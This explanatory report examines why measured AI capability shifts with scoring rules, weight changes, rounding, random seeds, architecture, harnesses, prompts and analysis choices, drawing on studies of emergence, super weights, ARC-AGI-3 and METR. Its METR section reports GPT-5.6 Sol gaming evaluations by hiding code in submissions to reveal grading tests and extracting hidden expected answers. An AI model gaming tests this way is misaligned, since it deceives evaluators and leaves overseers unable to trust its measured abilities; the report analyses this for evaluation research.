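The formula pⁿ also underlies a dispute about whether larger models gain abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists some of their examples, including multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

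In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that all-or-nothing scoring can create such jumps. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a score such as exact match, which gives credit only for a perfect answer, can leap while the probability of each correct token (a short piece of text, such as a word or a digit) rises smoothly. Suppose six models of increasing size do sums with ten-digit answers, each digit is one token, and mistakes are independent:

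| Model | Digits right | Average digits wrong per answer | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| B | 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| C | 70% | 3 | 3% |
| D | 80% | 2 | 11% |
| E | 90% | 1 | 35% |
| F | 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Scored digit by digit, model F improved on E by no more than B improved on A. But a researcher who looked only at whole answers would conclude that models A to C can't add and that F has suddenly learned to.

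Exact match is still a useful score. Hou and colleagues defend it for problems with only one right answer. A bank, for example, can't use a sum with only nine of its ten digits correct. But a jump in exact match doesn't show that something equally sudden happened inside the model.

Schaeffer and his co-authors allowed that some jumps might be genuine, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), and later researchers have looked for them. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a reply from Du and colleagues that abilities appear once a model's training loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) falls to a certain level, and that this threshold remains under smoother scoring. It also reports a different objection from Lu and colleagues that many supposedly emergent abilities come from larger models making better use of examples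 in the prompt.

The best evidence for genuine jumps comes from studying the internal workings of models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that some abilities arise sharply even when the score is the probability of the correct token, at a point that varies by chance between training runs. It also found that altering a few attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one place in a text to another, brought out an ability earlier than it would otherwise have appeared, which ties the jump to those heads.

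A smooth curve can also hide sudden jumps in individual skills. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) recounts a 2023 proposal by Michaud and colleagues that models learn skills in separate units, the most common first. If a test covers a thousand such skills and a model learns each one abruptly at a different time, its average score rises almost smoothly.

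The debate was still unresolved in late 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, concludes that scoring explains some of the reported jumps but not all, and that nobody yet knows which ones reflect a change in a model's internal workings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are.

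### Telling one kind of jump from another

Part of the dispute arises because people use the same word for sudden changes in the score, in the usefulness of the output, and in the mechanism a model has learned.

A jump caused by the scoring rule is the easiest kind to detect, because anyone with the original answers can score them again. If the scores rise gradually once partial credit is given, as they do for the ten-digit sums, the rule caused the jump. Testing the same system on tasks of several lengths also helps, because a jump caused by scoring should shift with the length of the task.

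A jump in usefulness can remain after this check. Suppose an employee's time on a task costs $100. An agent's attempt costs $5, checking it costs $40, and the employee does the task whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability s, the average cost is

$45 + $100 × (1 − s),

which is less than $100 only if s is above 45 percent. At the 37 percent that 99 percent accuracy gives on 100 steps, using the agent costs $108 per task, so the employer does better without it. At 61 percent the cost is $84. Half a percentage point per step has made the agent worth using, and no change in scoring will undo that. But the line at 45 percent depends on the cost of checking. If checking cost $10, the line would be at 15 percent and both agents would be worth using.

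Task length can produce a similar line. *agent economics a botec on feasibility*, a forum post, combines Ord's half-life with running costs to argue that a sharp boundary separates tasks worth giving to an agent from those that aren't, and that lower prices hardly move it. The simplest version assumes that the agent retries until it succeeds and that detecting failures is free. If the agent costs c per hour of human work and a person costs w, the two break even at a task length of h × log₂(w/c), where h is the half-life. An agent at a tenth of the human price is worth using for tasks up to 3.3 half-lives long, and one at a hundredth for tasks up to 6.6. Doubling the half-life would extend the boundary as much as that tenfold price cut. The boundary is less sharp if long tasks are easier than a constant failure rate implies.

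To show that a model has suddenly changed how it works, researchers need to look inside it or test it on unfamiliar cases. For example, a model that has memorised many sums might learn to carry digits from one column to the next. Its accuracy should then rise on sums longer than any in its training, and disabling the parts that do the carrying should bring back the old mistakes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends interventions like this after simpler checks, such as changing the prompts, removing worked examples and comparing questions of equal difficulty. Changing the prompts can cause a jump by itself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A new prompt does not change the model's weights, so the model could already do more than its earlier score suggested.

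Only a jump in mechanism would create a capability threshold that doesn't depend on the scoring rule or the price of labour. A usefulness threshold is real for an employer, but it moves when costs change. There is no particular reason for either threshold to fall at the human score. A model that learns to carry digits might go straight from worse than most people at long sums to better than all of them, passing the median person's score on the way. Human-level AI in the broad sense would require many such mechanisms. If models learn them at different times, overall performance could pass the human average without any sudden change at that point.

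## Changes inside the model: weights, training runs and architecture

Llama-7B, a language model from 2023, has about seven billion weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one of them to zero, and the model's average score on seven tests fell from 70 to 35 percent. When they kept that weight and zeroed 7,000 other very large ones, the average fell only to 69 percent.

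### One weight among billions

The damaged model's score of 35 percent overstates its ability, because most of the tests are multiple-choice and guessing earns points. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, its score fell from 73.5 to 0.5 percent. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between at each point, rose from about 6 to about 1,200.

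Yu and colleagues call this a "super weight" and found no more than six in any model they examined. It sits in an early layer, where it multiplies a number that is already large. Later layers add to their input instead of replacing it, so the resulting huge value carries through to the end of the network. One effect is to lower the probability of common words such as "the". Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81 percent. Without the super weight, its top choice was "the", at 9 percent. Restoring the huge value by hand recovered only about 42 percent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways.

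In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the published super weights in five models, and all five collapsed. In five other models they zeroed the two largest weights, with no effect. They conclude that not every model has this weakness, but their test can't show this because the largest weights may not be super weights. Yu and colleagues had already shown that most large weights are harmless, and they find super weights by tracing unusually large signals through the network.

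How severe the damage looks also depends on the test. OLMo-7B, one of the five models, saw its perplexity rise from about 10 to 42,000, but it still answered 60.5 percent of a set of easy science questions correctly, down from 73.3 percent. Guessing would earn about 25 percent, since each question has four options. The test only compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers, so the right answer can still get the highest probability when the model can no longer write a sentence.

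Many newer models use a mixture of experts, in which a layer contains a set of small subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each piece of text. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and ten of the 15,677 in DeepSeek-R1, both models from 2025. The table gives scores in percent:

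| Model and test | Intact | "Super experts" removed | Other experts removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, easy science questions | 79.5 | 76.1 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3, broad academic quiz | 77.8 | 56.0 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3, school mathematics | 89.6 | 42.4 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard science questions | 71.5 | 5.1 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, competition mathematics | 79.3 | 0 | 77.7 |

DeepSeek-R1's perplexity rose from 3.3 to 5.2, much less than the damaged Llama-7B's, but its scores on long problems fell almost to zero. This drop is consistent with small errors building up over a long chain of reasoning, but the model may also have stopped producing readable answers.

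Removing an expert is a cruder change than removing a single weight, because an expert contains millions of weights. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) looked for single critical weights in several mixture-of-experts models. Only the Qwen3 model stopped writing coherent text when he zeroed them, and the weights responsible were in the three experts that Su and colleagues had identified. Wesel suggests that training methods which spread work evenly among experts usually prevent any one weight from becoming so important. He hasn't tested this explanation, and his sample was small.

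Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, found another way to locate critical weights. They multiply each weight by the slope of the model's error with respect to it, which estimates how much a small percentage change in that weight would alter the error. When they used this method to choose about 1,500 of the roughly three billion weights in Llama-3.2-3B and set them to zero, the model's scores on most of their tests fell nearly to zero. Two 2025 models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B, also collapsed after similarly tiny changes. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by size alone or slope alone did much less damage.

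Recent models still have tiny critical parts, though a single critical weight seems less common in mixture-of-experts models than in older designs.

### Fewer bits per weight

Companies often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run. A weight stored in 16 bits can take any of about 65,000 values, and one stored in 4 bits can take only 16. In the simplest method, the software spaces the allowed values evenly between the smallest and largest weight in a block and rounds each weight to the nearest one.

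Suppose the weights in a block lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Rounding them to 16 evenly spaced values gives steps of about 0.013. If one weight in the block is 1.0, the same 16 values have to cover a range of 1.1, so the steps grow to about 0.073 and all the other weights round to just four values. Clipping the large weight to 0.1 would restore the smaller steps, but it could ruin the model if that weight is a super weight. Yu and colleagues instead set the super weight aside, clip the other large weights, round everything, and then put the super weight back at full precision. This let them apply simple rounding to much larger blocks. Preserving the huge signal the super weight creates also made simple rounding competitive with a well-known, more elaborate method for compressing a model's signals.

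According to Graphcore, a chip company, a 2024 paper found that neither 16 bits, then the usual precision, nor very low precision such as 4 bits seemed optimal. Datta and colleagues report competitive results on Gemma3-12B when using their score to choose which groups of weights to keep at higher precision.

Rounding probably harms performance on long tasks first. Suppose it lowers a model's accuracy per step from 99.9 to 99.8 percent. If errors are independent, the model's success rate on five-step tasks falls from 99.5 to 99.0 percent, which most tests would miss, but on 1,000-step tasks it falls from 37 to 13.5 percent. The Qwen3 results fit this pattern, since mathematics suffered far more than easy questions, but they came from removing experts, which is a much harsher change than rounding. A direct test would run one model at 16, 8 and 4 bits on problems sorted by length. Until someone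 runs this test on a particular model, a human-level score at 16 bits is weak evidence that the 4-bit copy a customer may be using is also human-level.

### The same training run, repeated

Chance affects what a model learns, because training starts from random weights and presents the examples in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so two runs can have the same design, data and budget and differ only in their seeds.

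In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers (the design behind most current language models) to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained each model size 200 times, with a different random seed each time. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned to add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high.

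The runs still split into two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured how badly each model predicted its worst digit, a score with no pass/fail threshold. They were checking whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the groups, a possibility raised by earlier arguments about emergent abilities.

An invented example shows what this does to the idea of a scale at which a capability appears. Suppose a run that learns a skill scores 90 and a run that doesn't scores 5. A laboratory trains one model at each size, from the smallest upwards:

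| Model size | Runs that learn the skill | Average score over many runs | Chance that the laboratory first succeeds at this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5 | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5 | 27% |
| 3 | 50% | 47.5 | 31.5% |
| 4 | 70% | 64.5 | 22% |
| 5 | 90% | 81.5 | 8.5% |

If people score 60, the average run passes them at size 4. But the laboratory has a better than two-in-three chance of passing them at a smaller size. The skill will seem to appear at whatever size the laboratory succeeds, and a second laboratory following the same recipe could easily report a different size.

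"The scale at which a capability appears" could therefore mean the smallest size at which any run succeeds, the size at which half do, or the size at which nearly all do. The first can be a sharp boundary. In the addition experiments, successful runs appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers, and networks with one layer never succeeded, however wide. Most runs did not succeed until the networks were larger.

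There is less evidence from real language models. Zhao and colleagues reset the last part of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from 2024, to random values and retrained it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. They repeated this 80 times. When questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, some runs scored near zero and others reached 25 percent or more. Every run of the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on the same mixture scored around 25 percent or better. Since guessing earns 25 percent, the runs differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the right format. Training a leading model from scratch 80 times would be far too expensive, so it is hard to know how lucky its developer was.

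### Swapping the architecture

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tests larger changes by training small models with different components. It expresses each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new design reaches the same prediction error with a tenth of the compute, its gain is 10.

Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer and put back four features from around 2017, such as the older way of marking each word's position. This made training less efficient, but the loss of efficiency hardly varied with the model's size. Most individual improvements raised training efficiency by less than a factor of two.

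Before transformers replaced them, many language models were LSTMs, which read text in order and carry a running summary forward. Transformers needed about an eighth as much computing as LSTMs to reach an easy target for prediction error, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the computing budgets of 2023 and estimate a 352-fold gain in computing efficiency for an early transformer over an LSTM.

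The gain grows because the error falls at different rates. Suppose that, above a floor no model can get below, the old design's error is aC^(−α) when it uses computing C, and the new design's error is bC^(−β). Setting the two errors equal gives a gain of

k × C^(1 − α/β),

where k is a constant that depends on a, b and β. If the two exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every size. If α/β is 0.8, the gain grows by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6, each time computing increases tenfold, and by about 16 when it increases a millionfold. A gain of 2 in a small model would then become 32 in a large one. A change with a gain of 0.5, which makes the small model worse, would become a gain of 8.

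A laboratory that tests ideas only on small models could therefore reject the one that matters most. But the estimate of 352 depends heavily on small differences in the exponents. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023. A better-tuned LSTM might also narrow the gap. The study covers only innovations up to 2023, so it doesn't measure these gains in models from 2025 or 2026.

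*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), a guest post for Epoch AI, reaches a similar conclusion. Josephson's team added components to a version of GPT-2 with 165 million weights. Three that are useful at every scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5. Multi-query attention gave no gain, because it saves memory, which hardly matters in a small model but became valuable as models grew. The team tested only one size of model, so the division into changes that need scale and changes that don't rests largely on earlier papers. Josephson reports the researcher Tom Davidson's objection that laboratories can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal many effects that would be invisible at 165 million weights.

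A measured gain in efficiency depends on the baseline as much as a claim of human-level performance depends on the comparison group. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from adding a mixture of experts to a transformer as roughly twofold at every size. If developers build such models with ever more computing, their efficiency improves by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers. None of these figures can be converted directly into a level of ability, because they measure errors in predicting text rather than scores on tasks that people also do.

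### Goertzel's missing components

Ben Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher, thinks general intelligence depends on several components working together. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) imagine a human-level system with ten critical components. With only eight of them, the system would be dramatically impaired, and with six or seven it might hardly work at all. Goertzel calls this dependence cognitive synergy. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) describes it mathematically, in terms of different kinds of memory whose learning processes help each other when one gets stuck.

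The simplest version multiplies the components' contributions. If losing any component cuts performance to 30 percent of what it was, a system with eight of the ten components performs at 9 percent of the full level, and one with six performs at under 1 percent. If each component instead added a tenth of the full level, the same systems would perform at 80 and 60 percent. When contributions multiply, a developer could therefore be two-thirds of the way to human-level AI and still have a system that scores close to zero.

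Goertzel and Wigmore also claim that, on any particular test, a simple program built for that test will do better than an unfinished general system. They call this "tricky" cognitive synergy. If so, scores on such tests favor the wrong projects, and a lack of impressive results doesn't show that a project is failing. They say they have proved none of this. A survey by Goertzel (2014) still describes measures of partial progress as "controversial and problematic".

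The removal experiments only appear to support him, because they don't show that a system designed without the removed part would fail. DeepSeek-R1 could do almost nothing without ten of its experts, but it had come to rely on them during training. Some of the mixture-of-experts models that Wesel tested had no single critical weight and still wrote good text.

Retraining is a fairer test, and its results mostly count against a strict version of the claim. When Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers without several modern components, the models needed more computing, but their performance didn't collapse. The components also helped each other less than strong synergy would predict. The separate gains, including the one from switching from LSTM to transformer, multiply to 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders (2024)* reports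 that removing 30 to 50 percent of a language model before retraining it to represent the meaning of texts increased training error only slightly.

Goertzel could fairly answer that these are engineering details, whereas he means components such as long-term memory and planning. Hendrycks and colleagues' scores come closer to testing his claim. GPT-5 got zero for long-term memory storage but full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. The missing ability evidently did not weaken all its other abilities, although it may limit work that takes weeks. The "tricky" claim also looks weaker than it did in 2011, because general-purpose language models now do well on many tests that nobody built them for, although specialised programs remain much stronger at some tasks, such as chess.

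A defender can still say that language models are sophisticated narrow systems rather than partly finished general ones. That reply makes the claim hard to test, because it lets the defender dismiss any partial success. A proper test would require listing the critical components in advance, training systems that each lack one, and comparing them on a wide range of tasks.

### Why breaking is easier than improving

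Researchers have found single weights whose removal ruins a model, but nobody has reported turning a poor model into an excellent one by changing a single weight. Yu and colleagues also tried to improve models by multiplying these "super weights" by factors between zero and three. The best factor raised accuracy by only a tiny amount.

Training itself explains much of this difference. If we change one weight by a small amount δ, the model's error changes by approximately

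gδ + ½hδ²,

where g is the slope of the error and h its curvature. Training moves each weight in whichever direction reduces the error, until g is close to zero. Near such a low point h is positive, so increasing the weight and decreasing it both make the error worse. For most weights h is so small that hardly anyone would notice. Researchers who look for breakable parts are searching for the few exceptions, whereas training has already found and used most of the easy improvements.

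This argument applies to the average error on the training data, so small changes can still help with a particular task that training did not emphasise. Subramanian and colleagues retrained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in OLMo-1B, a smaller relative of OLMo-7B, on science questions, and its score rose from 60.7 to 64.2 percent in a single run. A method that adjusts whole layers through 2.1 million added numbers reached 66.9 percent in one run but averaged only 62.9 over ten seeds. When the team retrained only what they called the top super weights, the score fell to about 25 percent. Most of those were probably ordinary large weights, since the team retrained at least 100 and Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model.

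The most striking exception is *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, a 2026 paper that Subramanian and colleagues cite. Its method trains only 13 numbers, but each one shifts many of the model's weights together. Training them probably brings out abilities that the model already had from its original training.

Improvements to architecture and training are also mostly small. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that leading companies often find changes that help as much as having about 1.2 times the computing power, sometimes 2 times, and once in a while 10 times. Ten gains of 1.2 times would multiply to about 6 times, or less if they overlap, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Companies keep many of these discoveries secret, so published studies may make large improvements look rarer than they are.

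Most small changes do almost nothing, as the random removals show, but a few destroy the model's abilities, and a simple search can find those few. Small changes rarely produce large gains in a well-trained model unless they draw on abilities it already has or fix a fault. The number of altered weights is therefore a poor guide to whether a modified model's old score still applies, since changing one weight may make a model useless, while rounding billions of them may leave it working almost as well as before.

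## Changes around the model: prompts, tools, memory and running time

A model's measured level can also change a lot while its weights stay the same. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter. To compare either figure with people, we need to know how ARC Prize scores the games and how well its human testers did.

### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

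Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and allows up to seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. Players have to work out the rules and the goal. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. Under the scoring described in the benchmark's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), only actions that affect the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points. Human testers had to stop after 30 minutes.

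If the human baseline for a level is h actions and a system takes a actions, its score for the level is

(h/a)²,

up to a cap slightly above full marks. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more, so in a game of five levels the last is worth five times as much as the first. The final score is the average over all the games.

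Astra could therefore have scored 62.7 percent by finishing every level with about 26 percent more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on some levels and never finishing the others, so the score doesn't show what share of the levels it finished. The second is probably closer to the truth, because ARC Prize observes that once leading models work out a game, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do.

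ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level finished that late would earn at most 4 percent. But a model stopped on the second level also can't attempt the later ones, which count the most, so a slow learner that would have played them well could lose much more than 4 percent.

The human baseline comes from members of the public who played at a testing centre in San Francisco, usually at least ten for each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline for each level was originally the second-best player's count. ARC Prize later switched to the median player's count, which raised scores for both people and AI by about half a percentage point.

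ARC Prize describes the games as 100 percent solvable by humans, which means that at least two people finished each one. On the 25 public games, ARC Prize's testers succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. The two-person rule is fairly easy to satisfy. If only one person in five can finish a game and ten people try it, there is a 62 percent chance that at least two will succeed.

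When the benchmark came out, the leading models scored below 1 percent. A forum commenter, momom2, called the contrast with "100% human-solvable" basically p-hacking, meaning that ARC Prize had arranged the analysis to get a striking result. That seems harsh, because ARC Prize published its selection rule. But the human figure counts games that at least two people finished, while the AI score also drops for wasted moves, so the two percentages measure different things.

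The average person's score would be more useful to know. OpenAI estimated it at 48 percent from the official gameplay logs, and momom2 estimated 40 to 80 percent from the published graphs. OpenAI's estimate is for the public games, but ARC Prize tested Astra on its Semi-Private set, 55 games that it keeps off the web and shows only to the companies whose models it tests.

ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly harder than the public ones for both people and AI, but ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder. In the official harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the leaderboard's private ones, which fits the paper better. If the paper is right, Astra's 62.7 percent is probably well above the average tester. If the policy is right, the average tester might score higher on the private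 games than on the public ones. When ARC Prize checks a submission, it accepts a gap of up to 15 points between the two sets. A gap that large would put the average tester at 63 percent on the private games, level with Astra's lower score.

### What the Provider Adapter changes

The Standard harness keeps only the notes that a model writes for itself, while the Provider Adapter also keeps its private reasoning and summarises older history. ARC Prize ran Astra in both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

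| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

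The Standard harness gives every company's model the same interface, so its scores are the fair ones for comparing Astra with older or rival models that nobody has run in an adapter. On its launch page, OpenAI instead compares Astra's adapter score with Standard scores for Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and explains in a footnote that Astra ran with two changed settings. The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, is based on an even less equal comparison, because Sol scored 38.3 percent on the public games in OpenAI's harness, while Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on the private games in the official harness.

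The case for also counting the Provider Adapter is that it matches how customers use Astra and treats the model more like the human testers, who kept their reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize emphasises that humans and AI received identical information, which is true of what the game showed them, but a person who has worked out that blue tiles open doors can remember it on the next turn without writing it down.

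In March ARC Prize had planned to keep all harness scores off its official leaderboard. It had hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of the game tr87, but stayed at 0 on bp35. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes from such results that the gains don't carry over to unseen games.

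The example is weak evidence for that conclusion. The harness helped with at least one unfamiliar game, tr87, which the researchers hadn't used to build it. bp35 may simply be hard, since people finished it less often than any other public game.

A better reason for caution is that a harness can contain the answers. ARC Prize released one that scores 100 percent on every public game by replaying human moves. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, has since said that he rejects harnesses made for it but accepts general settings available to all of a company's customers, according to The Decoder. He acknowledges that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", which he can accept if testers report the settings and the cost.

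### Running time

More running time usually costs more money, as it did for o3 on ARC-AGI-1, but Astra's best score in the Standard harness came from its cheapest run. Raising the effort from low to max added 45 points and cut the cost by almost a third. This is probably because the model works out the game sooner and needs fewer moves when it reasons more before each one.

In the Provider Adapter harness, extra reasoning made little difference to Astra's scores, with all six between 96.7 and 99.9 percent. A tester who used only the Standard harness would conclude that reasoning effort has a very large effect.

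Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because ARC Prize publishes results from a single run. Chance might also explain why Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. The 45-point gain is harder to attribute to chance, since the score rises at every step from low to max effort.

All 12 runs cost more than $17,000, well over ARC Prize's usual limit of $10,000. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $342 per game, roughly 27 times what ARC Prize paid a human tester per attempt before bonuses. Even this run does not meet a definition that requires human-level performance at a human price.

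### Tools and compute-equivalent gain

Tools can add abilities that a model doesn't have by itself. ARC Prize let Astra run its own code in a harness called PRO-LONG. In one maze game, the model wrote a program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where patrols would go, then used a fourth to check its predictions against the screen.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed comparing such improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have raised the model's score by the same amount. They estimated this gain from published results on tools, prompting methods, supporting software, ways of choosing among several answers, and extra training data. Most of the improvements had an estimated gain of more than fivefold, and some had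 more than twentyfold.

Suppose a model's score on some benchmark rises by 10 points each time its developer uses ten times as much training compute. If a tool adds d points, its compute-equivalent gain is then

10^(d/10).

A tool's gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise a benchmark score as much as the tool does. If the score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, a tool that adds 7 points has a gain of about 5, and one that adds 13 points has a gain of about 20. If the score rises by 20 points instead, the 13-point tool has a gain of only about 4.5. The gain therefore depends on how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with compute, and a gain measured on arithmetic may not apply to programming. Some tools have no sensible gain. For example, a web browser lets a model report this morning's news, which no amount of extra training would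 do.

Nobody can convert Astra's 37-point gain from the Provider Adapter into training compute without knowing how its Standard score would have risen with more training. Davidson and colleagues' figures are also a few years old, and many of the methods they reviewed are now built into companies' models. They also found, perhaps more importantly, that the further training needed to add such an improvement typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training, so many people who could never train a leading model can still improve one.

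### Prompts and graders

Even the punctuation of a question can change a model's score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the content of each prompt the same and changed only details such as spacing, capital letters and the marks that separate a label from its text. Llama-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Formatting still affected accuracy when models were larger or prompts included more worked examples.

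With a spread that large, the choice of format could move a model's score from far below people's to far above it. But a grading program can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. Suppose a model can answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If one prompt gets it to reply with a single letter, as the program expects, it scores 80. If another prompt leads it to write half of its correct answers as full sentences, which the program rejects, it scores 40, even though it still gets 80 right.

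*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), by Hua, Tang and colleagues, tested how much of the problem comes from grading of this kind. They ran seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. When another language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning, scores varied much less between prompts and the models' ranking became more consistent. They conclude that recent models are less sensitive to prompt wording than people had thought, and that much of the apparent sensitivity comes from rigid answer matching and from scoring the probabilities models assign to the listed options.

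Strict scores are still useful despite those results. If a company's software can read only a single letter, a full-sentence answer fails for that company even if it is correct. A judging model can also make mistakes, such as accepting a confident answer that is slightly wrong.

Prompts can also change what a model does. For one coding benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra a message, similar to one in its own coding product, that told it to avoid unnecessary test files and follow the project's conventions. OpenAI notes that it hadn't tuned this message for the benchmark. The message probably still helped, since the aim was to write code that a project could accept and, unlike a change in grading, a prompt can make the code itself tidier.

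### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

The way a test is analyzed afterward can also change the result. In March 2026 METR corrected its method for calculating time horizons, which cut its figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. A model that METR had credited with 12-hour tasks could drop to 9.6 hours, below a ten-hour threshold, even though the model itself had not changed. If time horizons double every four months, a 20 percent cut equals about 39 days of progress.

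A few months later, a decision about cheating made a far larger difference. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

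METR calculated the length of task that Sol completes half the time in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if the tester discards those attempts, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. Depending on how the tester counts cheating, tasks of this length could be beyond the model's time horizon, exactly at it or well within it.

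METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of what Sol can do. Counting cheating as failure is its standard method, but it can't show whether Sol could have solved those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a model this strong, so the interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. The estimate of over 270 hours is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. How much Sol cheats may also depend on the prompts in METR's harness and the exact wording of the tasks, so different instructions might have given three different figures.

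Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that adds thousands of pounds when someone puts on boots. It adds that, by the lowest estimate, Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At one doubling every four months, the gap between the lowest estimate and 270 hours equals more than 18 months of progress.

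METR judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI. The trend is reasonable evidence, but it would be least reliable for a model that had made a sudden advance, which is the case safety testers most need to catch. OpenAI also had the right to approve the report before publication, though METR says that the review was for confidential details and didn't change its conclusions.

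The best way to score cheating depends on why someone wants the number. An employer who wants working software should count a stolen answer as a failure. Someone who worries about AI systems breaking into computers should count the theft as evidence of skill, though time horizons in hours of honest human work measure that skill poorly.

### What a threshold should attach to

A model's score depends on its weights, the harness it runs in and its running budget. A capability threshold could apply to the weights alone, to the score in a fixed standard harness, or to the highest score anyone can get from the weights.

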